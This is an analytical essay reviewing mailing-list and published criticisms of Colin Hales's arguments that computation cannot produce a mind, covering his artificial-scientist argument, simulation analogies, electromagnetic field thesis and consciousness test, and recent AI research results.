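# Criticisms of Colin Hales's anti-computationalist and electromagnetic arguments

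## What Hales claims and who has answered him

Colin Hales is a Melbourne neuroscientist and former electrical engineer who argues that no computer program will ever amount to a mind. He wrote his doctorate on the electric and magnetic fields that brain cells produce. His University of Melbourne profile lists him as an honorary fellow in anatomy and physiology with fifteen scholarly works. He wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, and he thinks researchers have spent some seventy years on the wrong hardware. He is designing chips that would use an inorganic version of the brain's physics.

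Hales has argued publicly against computationalism since at least 2005. In August of that year he posted *Re: Kaboom* to the Everything List, an online group that debates theories of reality as a whole. He suggested that being a silicon computer might be like being a hot rock, and signed off with "Bye bye COMP". COMP is the list's shorthand for computationalism, though Hales and his critics have not always meant the same thing by it.

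### Computationalism and its neighbours

Most defenders of computationalism would define it as the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. A weaker thesis often goes by a similar name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the computational theory of cognition as the idea that cognition is a kind of computation, so the computations a system performs causally explain its behaviour. Someone could accept that and still doubt that computing produces experience. David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends the stronger thesis, which he calls computational sufficiency. He holds that mentality is an "organizational invariant", meaning that anything that preserves the brain's pattern of causes and effects preserves the mind, whatever its parts are made of, and that a computation can specify such a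 pattern.

Functionalism is the broader doctrine that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, whatever it is made of. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2005) treats functionalism as computationalism extended beyond computers, and draws from it the possibility of multiple realizability, which means that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems, such as a human and an octopus. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that a mind could run on any material that supports the right organisation.

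Hales accepts multiple realizability but rejects substrate independence. He would accept a mind in silicon, but he denies that any hardware will do so long as it runs the right program. In *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* he describes his planned chip as a form of inorganic artificial brain tissue, and in posts on Bluesky in December 2024 he explained that he wants "functional replicants" of the brain and has no interest in duplicates. Some functionalists hold a similar view. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), simulating a conscious system is not enough and duplicating its biology is unnecessary; the machine has to realise the relevant organisation in its own physical dynamics. Hales also requires certain physical dynamics, but he disagrees about which features of them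 count.

Hales defines computationalism much more broadly than is usual. In August 2009 he posted a definition that he said he had distilled from the literature. It equates a natural thing X with a computed model of X, provided the model is detailed enough and suitably embodied, and the mind is only one case of X. Bruno Marchal (2009) replied in the same thread, *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*, that "This is not comp". Marchal took the thesis to be "I am a machine", a claim about persons, and thought Hales had confused it with the claim that the universe is a machine. Marchal believed he could prove that the first claim rules out the second. He therefore agreed with Hales's conclusion but found the reasoning "not convincing at all". Hales answered that he had not made the definition up, that he found nothing scientifically meaningful in "I am a machine", and that he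 would go on refuting COMP as he had defined it.

Marchal's complaint has some force. If COMP is the claim that every natural thing is the same as its computed model, a single counterexample refutes it, such as a simulated storm that leaves the room dry. That example doesn't refute computationalism about minds, which is not a theory about weather. Readers therefore have to check which version of COMP each of Hales's arguments counts against.

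### Three claims and what each rests on

In *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature*, Hales (2011) makes his most elaborate argument. He asks whether an artificial scientist, a robot researcher run by a computer, could do original science on what nobody yet knows, as humans do. He finds that it could never propose or debate the idea that COMP is a law of nature, and from this single difference he concludes that COMP is false as a general claim. He takes the result to support the predictions that AGI built on COMP principles will not succeed and that computed models of human cognition will never create a mind. He also writes that if a computer-run scientist passed a test of scientific behaviour, the success would support COMP.

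Hales makes a simpler argument about simulation in *The modern phlogiston* (2012), an article for the website The Conversation. He points out that a computed fire burns nothing and a flight simulator never leaves Melbourne, and asks why anyone expects a computed brain to be an exception. The philosopher John Searle had made the same distinction between simulating a process and instantiating it in 1980, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still defends it. The usual answer, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) directs at Searle and not at Hales, is that a simulation preserves whatever depends only on the algorithm and loses whatever depends on the physical implementation. Searle's example of a simulated hurricane therefore can't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious until someone shows which of the two consciousness depends on. Both sides accept that a computed model lacks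 the physics of the thing modelled, but they disagree about whether a mind needs that physics.

Hales tied consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic fields in a 2014 paper, and set out the full argument with Marissa Ericson of the University of Southern California in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap* (Hales and Ericson, 2022). They start from the search for "correlates" of consciousness, the brain processes that accompany experience. Theorists have proposed many, including synchronised firing of neurons, a "global workspace" that shares information across brain regions, and the integration of information. Hales and Ericson hold that all of these are electromagnetic correlates under other names. They label this thesis C1 and reach it by elimination. The nuclear forces act inside the nucleus and gravity is at least sixteen orders of magnitude weaker than electromagnetism,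 so only electromagnetic fields are left to account for everything in a brain from the atom upwards. They say C1 is not a theory of consciousness, and concede that nothing in present physics specifies what it is like to be a field.

These claims start from different premises, so an objection to one seldom applies to the others. If the artificial-scientist argument fails because Hales is not justified in assuming that human beings are "informal systems", his term for systems whose statements are both inconsistent and incomplete, the simulation claim is unaffected because it doesn't involve informality, and so is C1, which rests on particle physics. If C1 is wrong and consciousness belongs to something outside known physics, as the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet proposed with his "conscious mental field", a computer running a brain model might lack that too, and might still fail as a scientist.

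Even if C1 is true, it does little to support the case against computers. Hales and Ericson write that a car, a computer and lunch are also electromagnetic field objects, and they leave machine consciousness to "a separate discussion". A functionalist can accept C1 and add that the brain's fields matter only for the organisation they carry. The case against computers needs a further premise, that the particular arrangement of fields in a brain does something a computed model leaves out. Hales and Ericson defend this premise by arguing that a modeller who abstracts the brain's information processing from the tissue cannot claim that nothing has been lost. This is fair, but it only shifts the burden of proof. They also stress that brain fields are the only known source of experience. But the same could be said of neurons or carbon chemistry, and a single known case cannot show which ingredient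 is responsible. Jason Resch (2022), in *New article: EM Field Theory of Consciousness*, a message to the Extropy mailing list, found the case against substrate independence compelling but still asked Hales whether an abstract model that included the field in its simulation could have a first-person perspective.

The claims are not fully independent. Showing that the simulation claim lacks support would not affect the 2011 argument. But if someone disproved the simulation claim by computing a brain that really thought like its original, the resulting machine could presumably do science and debate COMP like the original, and the 2011 conclusion would also be false. This would not refute C1, because the computer would itself consist of electromagnetic fields.

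### Intelligence and consciousness

"Mind" can mean intelligence (what a system can do) or consciousness (what it is like to be the system), which Hales calls the first-person perspective. He moves between the two senses, and some objections apply to only one of them.

Hales's 2012 article separates AI that solves specific problems, such as the chess machine Deep Blue, from AGI, which he calls "a modeller of the unknown". He was blunter in an interview with Tam Hunt, *Can computers ever be conscious?* (2025), where he said that intelligence is how a machine handles what it does not know and that the amount of it in present AI is "numerically zero". His criterion is that a machine acquires a new capability by itself, so even a long list of things AI can already do will not persuade him. This makes the claim difficult to test from the outside, and the test of scientific behaviour he offered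 in 2011 looks like the better standard.

Some of Hales's other remarks concern only experience. In *Turing Machines*, a 2011 exchange with Craig Weinberg, he wrote that being a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, is like being the pile of gear it consists of, whatever is on the tape. Discoveries made by a machine would count against the prediction that AGI on a computer must fail, but not against this claim, because they would leave open what the machine feels, if anything.

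Hales links intelligence to consciousness. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that the two can vary independently, but Hales told Hunt that this would turn out to be "rubbish", and that a machine without a first-person perspective would show a permanent deficit in behaviour. He gave no demonstration and said that someone would have to build an artificial version to settle it. He also declined to make any solid claim about whether robots running on his own chips would be conscious. If consciousness shows in behaviour, then a computer with no deficit is either conscious or a counterexample to his prediction. Resch had drawn a similar link in 2022, suggesting that if something can reliably catch a ball, something in it must be aware of where the ball is, and that awareness implies consciousness of some kind. By that reasoning, a ball-catching robot with an ordinary computer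 inside is already conscious to some degree.

### The critical record

Most of the criticism that names Hales is in the archives of the Everything, Extropy and AGI (artificial general intelligence) mailing lists. The fullest exchange took place in August 2009, after Hales announced a thirty-page refutation of computationalism, then under peer review. Marchal disputed the definition and also agreed with another member, Peter Jones, who complained that Hales was confusing levels. In the same thread, Quentin Anciaux (2009) accused Hales of assuming from the start what he then concluded, that AI cannot do science. Hales replied that his argument was a reductio, which supposes that COMP is true and looks for a circumstance that contradicts it. Anciaux answered that calling human beings informal systems already assumed that COMP was false.

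These are quick, unrefereed posts, and the ones from 2009 address a draft, two years before the paper came out. But Hales was there to answer them, an advantage that journal articles often lack.

Journals contain much less criticism of Hales. An archived copy of the 2011 paper's entry in PhilPapers, the main index of philosophical writing, shows no citations, though PhilPapers counts only those its own system detects. A few searches of PubMed and arXiv found one peer-reviewed criticism that names him, but those databases cover philosophy poorly, so there may be others. The criticism appears in John Sanfey's *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* (2026). Sanfey, an independent researcher with his own electromagnetic theory, criticises field theory, not the artificial scientist. His general complaint is about resonance theories, which describe consciousness as a nested hierarchy of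 synchronised fields. He writes that they struggle to explain what subjectivity is for without falling into an infinite regress or appealing to panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is a basic feature of matter. Sanfey agrees with Hales about computers, arguing that consciousness is a non-computational physical function.

Much of the other peer-reviewed attention comes from people who work with Hales. Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, credit him with coining the phrase "electromagnetic correlates of consciousness". Hunt, Schooler and colleagues (2024), in the editorial *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, which Hales co-wrote, restate C1 more cautiously, for "most physicalist theories", and acknowledge that some scholars regard the brain's fields as a by-product, like the whistle on a steam train. Hales was also an editor of the journal collection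 that contains both pieces and his own paper with Ericson. The abstract of Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, names ten people who have offered field approaches, but not Hales, perhaps because C1 is a claim about where to look for an explanation and does not supply one.

Johnjoe McFadden, who has a field theory himself, reports in *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* (2023) that neurobiologists and philosophers often ignore electromagnetic theories and that most published reviews omit them. Hales and Ericson cite major reviews of eight and thirteen theories that left fields out, and a later review of twenty-two that included them. The shortage of replies to Hales therefore should not be read as a judgment on him in particular. *Sensing Qualia* (2022), which discusses McFadden among others, expresses doubt that fields are the seat of consciousness and suggests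 that they are mostly causal by-products of brain activity. If that is right, it also counts against Hales's hopes for fields, but it was not a reply to him, so he cannot fairly be faulted for not answering it.

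## Can a computer-run scientist do science?

Hales outlined his argument about the artificial scientist on the Everything List in August 2009, in posts that a fellow member, ronaldheld (2009), in *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*, quoted at length. The paper of 2011 keeps the same core. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If COMP is true, nobody could tell a human scientist from a computer-run robot scientist by what they do.
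2. Human beings are informal systems. They can propose that COMP is a law of nature, and be wrong.
3. A scientist that runs on a fixed set of formal rules cannot do this, even if some of the rules modify others.
4. So the two scientists differ, and COMP is false.

The rules in premise 3 are a supposed law of nature for scientists that humans have discovered and loaded into the robot. The robot's body sends the program streams of numbers, and the program looks for patterns in them. Hales defines COMP so broadly that it allows no differences, so he needs only one. Someone who accepts his definition can still reject premises 2 and 3.

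Hales divides *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* into three scenarios. In scenario A, which concerns ignorance, he argues that someone who already knew everything could simulate a scientist, but the simulation would be pointless, so COMP is at best "trivially true". This seems to assume that the programmer has to supply the discoveries, but a programmer can instead supply a method for making them, as the designers of learning programs do. Scenario B contains the argument above. In scenario C, the artificial scientist studies itself and human beings, looking for the law that produces it. Hales says that passing a test of scientific behaviour here would support COMP, though he also expects the machine to be unable to cope with people who lie to it.

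### Contradictory people and consistent rules

Hales's evidence for premise 2 is that ordinary people with the same senses and mental capacities fervently hold contradictory beliefs. He calls a scientist a "correctable liar", because nothing distinguishes a new hypothesis from a lie when someone first states it. Another list member, Brent Meeker, objected that Hales was merely asserting that informal systems can do things formal ones can't. Hales answered that he had "measured" it and told Meeker to open his eyes.

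Anciaux pointed out that if COMP is true, a person is a program plus data and so not an informal system, and he asked where Hales had demonstrated otherwise. Hales had already said that he was arguing by reductio, but a reductio of COMP works only if a computationalist could accept its other premises. If "informal" means "not run by formal rules", a computationalist will reject premise 2. If it means only that people contradict themselves and don't know everything, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 then looks false, because the same can be true of programs.

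Hales told Anciaux that he meant informal "in the Godellian sense", after the logician Kurt Gödel, meaning both inconsistent and incomplete. No formal theory can be both in standard logic, because every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and cannot be incomplete. To that extent Hales is right. But a computer is not a theory, and it need not draw every conclusion that follows from the sentences in its memory.

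Even a program too simple to be much of a scientist could hold COMP, be wrong about it (if Hales is right) and then drop it, which is impossible for any formal system according to premise 3. Suppose the program has two rules. It adds every sentence it receives to a list, along with the number of observations behind it, and once an hour it looks for clashes and deletes whichever of the clashing sentences has the fewest observations. Its list contains "all metals are solid at room temperature", "mercury is a metal" and "mercury is liquid at room temperature". The list contradicts itself, and it is incomplete, since it doesn't include whether mercury is poisonous. At the next check, the program deletes the sentence about all metals, which came from a schoolbook and has no observations behind it. The two rules never conflict, even though the sentences do. If the first sentence were instead "COMP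 is a law of nature" and the others were reports of a robot failing where a human succeeds, the program would drop COMP in the same way.

Hales anticipated something like this when he told Anciaux that "formally handling inconsistency" is not the same as being an informal system that delivers it. He may be right, but his evidence that humans are informal is what they say and believe, and by that evidence the program is informal too. He would need another sign of informality that people have and programs lack, and he doesn't give one in his replies to Meeker and Anciaux.

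Marchal called the mistake "level confusion" and credited Peter Jones with spotting it. He didn't explain the term in that message, but he probably meant that a system's rules can be consistent at one level while its statements conflict at another. Hales (2009) draws much the same distinction in *An Empirical Framework for Objective Testing for P-Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*. He writes a person's outward beliefs as a function, Belief(x(t)), where x is the state of the nervous system at time t, down to the positions of its atoms and the values of its fields. The state changes smoothly, in line with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, while the beliefs can change abruptly and illogically. If a smoothly changing nervous system can produce contradictory beliefs, it is hard to see why a program with consistent rules could not.

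Marchal's own argument was that the idea of a machine universe refutes itself, because the people in it would also be machines, and by his proof the universe could not then be a machine. He thought that Hales, who wanted to keep an ordinary natural world, would have to deny that people are machines and put actual infinities into the brain, which Marchal found implausible.

### New information and faked evidence

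Meeker said he could write a program that constructs some of the statements humans make. Hales granted that a program could generate all of them and asked what that proved. He said the machine could never know when it was wrong. He argued that "Broken rules do NOT come labeled as broken" and that a programmer who tried to list in advance what every forgery looks like would fail. Meeker replied that a formal system can discover its mistakes "just like anybody else by receiving new information". He asked whether Hales was treating the AI as a closed system while allowing that human scientists are open ones.

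Hales's own set-up favours Meeker here, since the robot constantly takes in data from its sensors. Its rules stay fixed, but its conclusions depend on both the rules and the data. The program in the example dropped a false generalisation without changing its rules or having a list of forgeries, and humans aren't told which rules are broken either.

Meeker also asked how anyone could tell an informal system from one that nobody has formalised yet. The digits from a pseudo-random number generator, for example, look lawless to anyone who doesn't have the formula. The definition that Hales gave Anciaux about a week later doesn't help to tell the two apart, because it describes the pattern in a system's statements and not what produces them.

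In his reply to Anciaux, Hales shifted his argument. He now said that the artificial scientist could construct the statements needed to debate COMP but could never detect a world in which COMP is false, because the informal systems in that world could fake all the scientist's evidence. He then added that a brilliant virtual reality could fool a human just as completely, which seriously weakens the argument. If total fakery defeats both the human and the artificial scientist, it cannot be the difference between them, and if the fakery is sometimes imperfect, both have evidence to learn from. Hales remarked that a virtual reality that fools humans need not be made of computation, but even if that is so, it doesn't restore the difference.

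His remaining defence was that the difference disappears only if readers "project a human viewpoint" into the machine, which he said they must imagine as operating "in the dark". If COMP is true, he reasoned, manipulating symbols is all the machine needs. But even if the machine needs only computation, that computation might give it experience. Most defenders of computationalism take it to imply that a machine running the right computation would have experience, so Hales can't rule this out in a reductio that is supposed to grant COMP.

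### Hales's test for consciousness

In the 2009 paper, Hales argues that a scientist in the dark would fail because signals at the senses do not determine what caused them. A photon that hits the retina may have crossed a room or a galaxy, and the same protein changes shape either way. Infinitely many arrangements of the outside world would produce identical signals, so a system that has only the signals can't work back to the causes. Human scientists nevertheless find laws that hold for other observers. Hales concludes that something else connects scientists to the world, which he identifies as P-consciousness, a philosophers' term for subjective experience. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to show that a program can pick out the causes of its inputs no better than chance.

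By Hales's own account, though, the brain builds the visual scene from those same ambiguous signals. The scene should therefore be ambiguous too, unless the brain adds assumptions about what the world is usually like, and a programmer can also give a computer assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, including worlds with no regularities, and it would limit a brain as much as a computer. Hales says experience removes the ambiguity through processes "as yet undescribed", which leaves open whether a computer could carry them out.

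He built his proposed test, the P-Conscious Scientist Test, on this argument. The candidate is a robot with a limited energy supply and something like hunger. It explores a room containing a hidden source of energy that it doesn't know how to release. It then moves to a second room, where objects repeatedly arrange themselves in the pattern of a knight's move in chess (one step, a right turn, two steps) and release a little energy each time. Back in the first room, the robot has to make the same pattern out of different objects, against a marked corner of a polygon, within a time limit based on human trials. Its designers can't know beforehand what the rooms will contain, and it can't have any training in the subject. Human volunteers, in suits that limit them to the robot's abilities, would serve as controls. Hales suggests a computer-run candidate could serve as a placebo.

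Hales says that if the robot passes, it has visual P-consciousness, but failing doesn't show that it has none. A chimpanzee that passed would be conscious without being a scientist. The paper is a proposal and reports no trials.

In *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness*, which announced the paper to the Everything List, Hales (2009) wrote that to deny the test's validity is to deny that scientists are conscious. This doesn't follow, because someone can accept that every human scientist is conscious, and depends on consciousness, and still suspect that an unconscious machine could learn a knight's move. Hales compares the case with that of the neutrino, which physicists accept although nobody has seen one, and says that merely imagining the result without the cause would be no objection in physics. He is right about that, but physicists had a theory of how neutrinos produce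 the traces they measure, and Hales has no such theory for experience.

The placebo suggestion creates another problem. When a placebo works as well as the drug, researchers usually conclude that the drug does nothing. By the same reasoning, if a computer-run robot passed the test, they would conclude that the test does not detect consciousness. Hales would instead have to conclude that the computer was conscious, and by his 2011 argument the pass would also support COMP.

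Published assessments of the test are hard to find. In *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, Pittman and Hanks (2020) describe Elamrani and Yampolskiy's 2019 review of tests for machine consciousness proposed between 1950 and 2014, and add that the literature seems to contain no significant analysis of whether such tests are valid. They don't discuss Hales, but the same seems true of his test. Hales's five-page article *The well-tested young scientist* (2010) appeared in the same journal issue as a target article by the philosopher Aaron Sloman and Sloman's response to his commentators, who probably included Hales. In the target article, Sloman (2010) complains that authors use terms such as "phenomenal consciousness" in different ways, while most of them assume that the meaning is clear. His point is general, but it applies to any test that claims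 to detect P-consciousness.

### The AI record in 2026

Hales has also used the history of AI as evidence. In 2012 he pointed to AI's chronic failure to produce general intelligence. In 2019 he complained that computers learned about a million times more slowly than humans, lacked autonomy and failed when they encountered anything new. He granted that if a computed model ever fully matched natural intelligence, people could reasonably call the brain's physics irrelevant, but he said such a match never happens.

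The record now looks very different. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

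Protein design is closer to what Hales means by science, because a design has to work in the physical world. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

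Nobody had these answers in advance, so scenario A's objection that only someone who already knows everything could simulate a scientist does not apply to these results. Hales can't easily dismiss them as imitation either, because his 2009 paper calls mimicking an original scientific act "a logical impossibility", on the grounds that an actor needs a script and here there isn't one. Together the results badly weaken the claim of chronic failure, and with it the prediction that computers can't do original work on the unknown.

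These results don't pass Hales's test, because neither a theorem nor a protein that binds to its target is a law of nature. The models also had no robot bodies, and they had a great deal of prior training, which the test forbids. The results leave the question of autonomy partly open, since mathematicians had posed both problems long before. Human scientists often find their own problems, but Hales's test doesn't require this, since the testers set the problem and the designers supply the motivation.

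The results don't settle whether a computer-run scientist has experiences, unless one already accepts that original science requires experience. Specialists disagree about which machines could be conscious. According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, while David Chalmers in 2023 put the chance of AI consciousness within a decade at about 25%.

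Hales does not appear to have responded to the 2026 results. He told Hunt in 2025, before those results, that present AI has no intelligence at all. In 2019, however, he said he would compare computers and brains by the areas of knowledge they cover, how fast they learn and how well they cope with novelty. All three can be measured, and a machine could do well on the first but fall short on the other two.

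## Simulation, substrate independence and the Church–Turing thesis

Hales's claim about simulation rests on examples, such as the simulated fire that burns nothing and the flight simulator that goes nowhere in his 2012 article for The Conversation. In July 2011 he gave the Everything List a similar example about Gronk, an ancient hominid who paints flames on a rock, hangs meat over it and waits for it to cook. Hales concludes that nobody has ever produced a natural phenomenon by discarding its physics and computing a model of it, so producing AGI with a computer would be unprecedented.

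This argument is an induction, so its strength depends on how closely thought resembles the examples. Hales himself mentioned a case that doesn't fit when he recalled in 2019 that his aunt Pat had worked as a "computer", back when that was a job for people with pencil and paper. Electronic machines later took over the job. They use none of the physics of her brain, yet they do real arithmetic, not a simulation of it. Hales brought her up to make a different point, that computing the consequences of a theory is theoretical work whoever does it. But her arithmetic was also something a natural brain did, so there is a precedent for machines really performing at least one mental activity without the brain's physics. Hales could reply that the rest of thinking is more like fire than like arithmetic, but he would have to show that separately.

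### Telephones, aeroplanes and balloons

Jason Resch answered the Gronk story with other examples. A telephone carries a conversation without carrying the speaker's vibrations through the air, and a cochlear implant restores hearing by imitating the signals of the cochlear nerve. He wrote that saying thought needs biological material is like saying flight needs feathers. The feather comparison doesn't apply to Hales, who wants to build his own brain tissue from inorganic materials. The other two examples are better, but the telephone's earpiece still has to shake the air, and the implant still has to excite a living nerve. They show that a relay can use a different physical process if both ends still receive the signals they need, but they leave open whether a whole brain could consist of such relays.

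Ed Porter (2008) doubted that AGI researchers need the original phenomenon. On the AGI mailing list, he told Hales that by human-level AGI he meant a machine that understands language, makes sense of what it sees, has common sense and solves problems creatively, about as well as most people. Its methods need not match the brain's. Hales had argued that "a model of general intelligence" is a contradiction, because anyone who delivers general intelligence has delivered the real thing. This argument helps Porter more than Hales, because it allows that a capable enough machine would have actual intelligence, whereas a flight simulator never becomes flight, however good it is. Hales did insist that researchers need a scientific reason to expect their models to achieve general intelligence. Both men ended by calling the disagreement mostly semantic, which is fair as long as they were discussing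 competence and not experience.

Hales had drawn up a diagram with columns for a natural thing, an artificial version of it and a computed model of it. Matt Mahoney, writing on the same list in 2019, said that inventors had developed burners and aeroplanes without computer simulation, so the third column was unnecessary. He thought the computer belonged in the second column, since in AGI it is the artificial version of the brain, as an aeroplane is of a bird. Hales answered that the Wright brothers had kept the essential physics, because the wood and canvas wings in their wind tunnel produced lift as a bird's wing does, without the feathers.

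Hales's answer works for aeroplanes, but it didn't cover the hot-air balloons and electric heaters that Mahoney had also mentioned. A balloon rises because it is lighter than the air it displaces, so it flies without the physics of a wing, and an electric heater warms a room without combustion. The balloon shares only a real upward force with a bird, and the heater shares only real heat with a fire. Nobody can say which physics a thinking machine has to keep without first knowing what the corresponding effect of a mind is.

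A computed model of thinking will lack something essential if thinking resembles heat, but a good enough model will think if thinking resembles calculation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers accepts that most properties are like heat. Flying depends on height and digestion on chemistry, so a system can stop flying or digesting while keeping the same pattern of causes and effects. He argues that belief, learning and perception are different, because what makes a state a belief is its role among other states. He doesn't think experience is defined by its role, so he defends the claim about experience separately.

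A member of the AGI list who posted as WriterOfMinds compared intelligence to a story. *Moby Dick* is still *Moby Dick* whether someone reads it aloud or prints it, though sound waves and ink are physically different. The comparison works for intelligence if intelligence lies in the information a system produces, but it doesn't work for experience, since a book experiences nothing. Hales's analogy assumes that a mind is a physical effect and his critics' assumes that it is a pattern, so each assumes what the other side denies.

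*Questioning Computationalism*, an online essay, goes beyond analogy with an argument it attributes to Sahil. When a simulated person thinks about temperature, they think about the simulated temperature, not the heat of the chips running the simulation. The simulation has therefore removed a connection that a living body needs to maintain itself. This loss is real, but it seems to come from the simulated surroundings, and engineers could restore the connection by giving the program readings from a thermometer on its own processor.

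### Replacing neurons one at a time

Resch also asked Hales in 2011 about a person with a damaged primary auditory cortex, the first area of the brain's surface to process sound. If a chip took over that area's function, would the person still be deaf because the hearing was only simulated? And if surgeons kept replacing parts of the brain with functional equivalents, at what point would intelligence stop?

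Chalmers uses a reductio to argue that causal organisation fixes experience. Suppose a brain and a silicon copy have the same causal organisation but different experiences. Replacing the neurons a few at a time produces a series of systems between the two. Somewhere in the series are two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet differ in experience. Chalmers imagines installing a silicon equivalent beside the neural circuit that distinguishes them, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, say from red to blue. But the two circuits do the same job, so the person's memories, judgements and words are the same either way. If someone flipped the switch repeatedly, the person's experience would alternate between red and blue without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this absurd and so rejects the initial supposition.

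The argument relies on his view that noticing is a functional state. A critic could say that the person does notice, but in a way that never affects speech, memory or action. Chalmers calls this a "thin event", and it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for it.

The best known attempts to build artificial neurons don't test the argument. In December 2019 Alain Nogaret of the University of Bath and his colleagues described silicon circuits that accurately mimic the electrical properties of nerve cells, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns*. The team hopes the circuits will lead to implants, but no such circuit has yet replaced part of anyone's visual experience.

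Hales would call those circuits models. He made the same objection to the thought experiment in 2019, saying that it replaced neurons with a silicon model and "did not create a silicon neuron". The objection is sound if the chip leaves out some way that neurons affect each other, such as through their electric fields. Such a chip is not a functional equivalent, so Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to it. But Chalmers can specify a chip that reproduces the missing effects. *Questioning Computationalism* describes what may be a growing movement towards "fine-grained functionalism", which keeps the functionalist outlook but treats low-level biology as more relevant than earlier versions did. A functionalist of this kind could require a substitute to reproduce the field as well.

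Suppose the better chip contains a processor that calculates what the missing neuron would have done, along with hardware that delivers the same chemical signals and emits the same field at every point outside the chip. The neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they received before. Hales might accept this chip because it restores the real field, or reject it because it still runs a model. In *Neuromorphic Chips*, a message to the Extropy list, Hales (2022) described his planned hardware as "No model. No software. Just physics", which suggests that he would reject the chip. He would then have to explain what is lost when the chip contains a model, given that every effect on the rest of the brain is the same.

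The case becomes harder for Hales if engineers merge two neighbouring chips into one that calculates both neurons and the field between them. Nothing has to emit that field any more, because no neuron is there to receive it. Merging all the chips would leave one computer in the skull, with a real field only at its edges. If the calculations are accurate, the person would behave as before. Chalmers describes a similar process in which tiny demons replace a brain's neurons, and neighbouring demons are merged until one does all the work.

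If Hales thinks the person has lost all experience along the way, the loss has not affected behaviour, which would contradict his 2025 statement to Hunt that a machine without a first-person perspective would show a permanent deficit. If he thinks the behaviour would change, he has to say what the calculations get wrong. He could argue that no computer will ever be fast enough to do them, but that would be a limit on engineering, not on what computation can achieve.

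A participant in *Is Artificial Life Conscious?*, a 2022 discussion on the Extropy list, made a related argument that was not addressed to Hales. The participant argued that people can make hammers from many materials because hammering is inseparable from the behaviour that goes with it, and that the same is true of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If qualia were separable from behaviour, there could be a partial zombie, such as someone who has lost all visual experience but still describes the view and sincerely believes that he sees it. The hammer comparison adds little, because hammering is defined by what it does, and the dispute is over whether experience is too. The partial zombie is the better argument, and it challenges Hales's position in the same way as the merged chips.

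In 2019, Hales promised a revised version of the thought experiment. He said the experimenter's choices could lead to either a model or a replica of the brain's physics. In a post from the same period, he proposed comparing one brain function before and after its physics was replaced, and looking for effects on consciousness and the capacity to learn. The finished version is hard to find, and he may never have posted it.

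### From Turing machines to minds

People who defend the possibility of machine minds often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, but the thesis is several steps away from their conclusion.

| Claim | Content | Does it need functionalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | A Turing machine can calculate whatever a step-by-step procedure can calculate | No |
| Physical Church–Turing thesis | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute | No |
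| Computers can simulate brains | A program can reproduce a brain's activity closely enough to yield behaviour the brain might have produced | No |
| Simulation is enough for intelligence | With a suitable body and enough speed, a computer running that program would be intelligent | Only in the weak sense that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do |
| Simulation is enough for experience | The same computer would have a first-person perspective | Yes, or some other principle that ties experience to organisation |

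The original Church–Turing thesis concerns procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper, and it implies nothing about brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two physical versions. The modest version covers only processes that someone could use to compute a function, with readable inputs and outputs and repeatable results. The bold version covers every physical process, and it is probably false. If radioactive decay is truly random, for example, then almost certainly no Turing machine could produce an endless record of when atoms decay.

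Randomness of this kind doesn't prevent a computer from simulating a brain, because the simulation doesn't have to match what a particular brain does on a given occasion. Chalmers argues that background noise in the brain would swamp very small differences, so a simulation need only produce behaviour that the brain might have produced if the noise had been slightly different. He also thinks the evidence strongly favours computable laws of physics. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, are more cautious. They deny that the universe is a computer but point out that it could still be computable, and they treat the computability of physics as an open question. The belief that computers can simulate brains therefore relies on evidence about physics as well as on mathematics.

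The last step needs a philosophical premise. In the Extropy discussion, Resch (2022) wrote that the equivalence of all known forms of computation leads to substrate independence, "especially if one rejects the possibility of zombies". He was not answering Hales. His qualification is essential because the equivalence means only that different machines can compute the same things. Anyone who thinks a zombie could behave exactly like a person can accept the equivalence and still deny that the machines would have the same experiences.

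In a message that Marchal quoted in August 2009, Hales called the Church–Turing thesis "perfectly right but simply irrelevant". If he meant irrelevant to experience, he was right that the thesis doesn't settle the matter. But he also predicts that AGI on a computer must fail, and the physical version of the thesis matters a great deal to that prediction. If a computer can reproduce everything a brain does to its body, it is hard to see why the computer couldn't be as intelligent.

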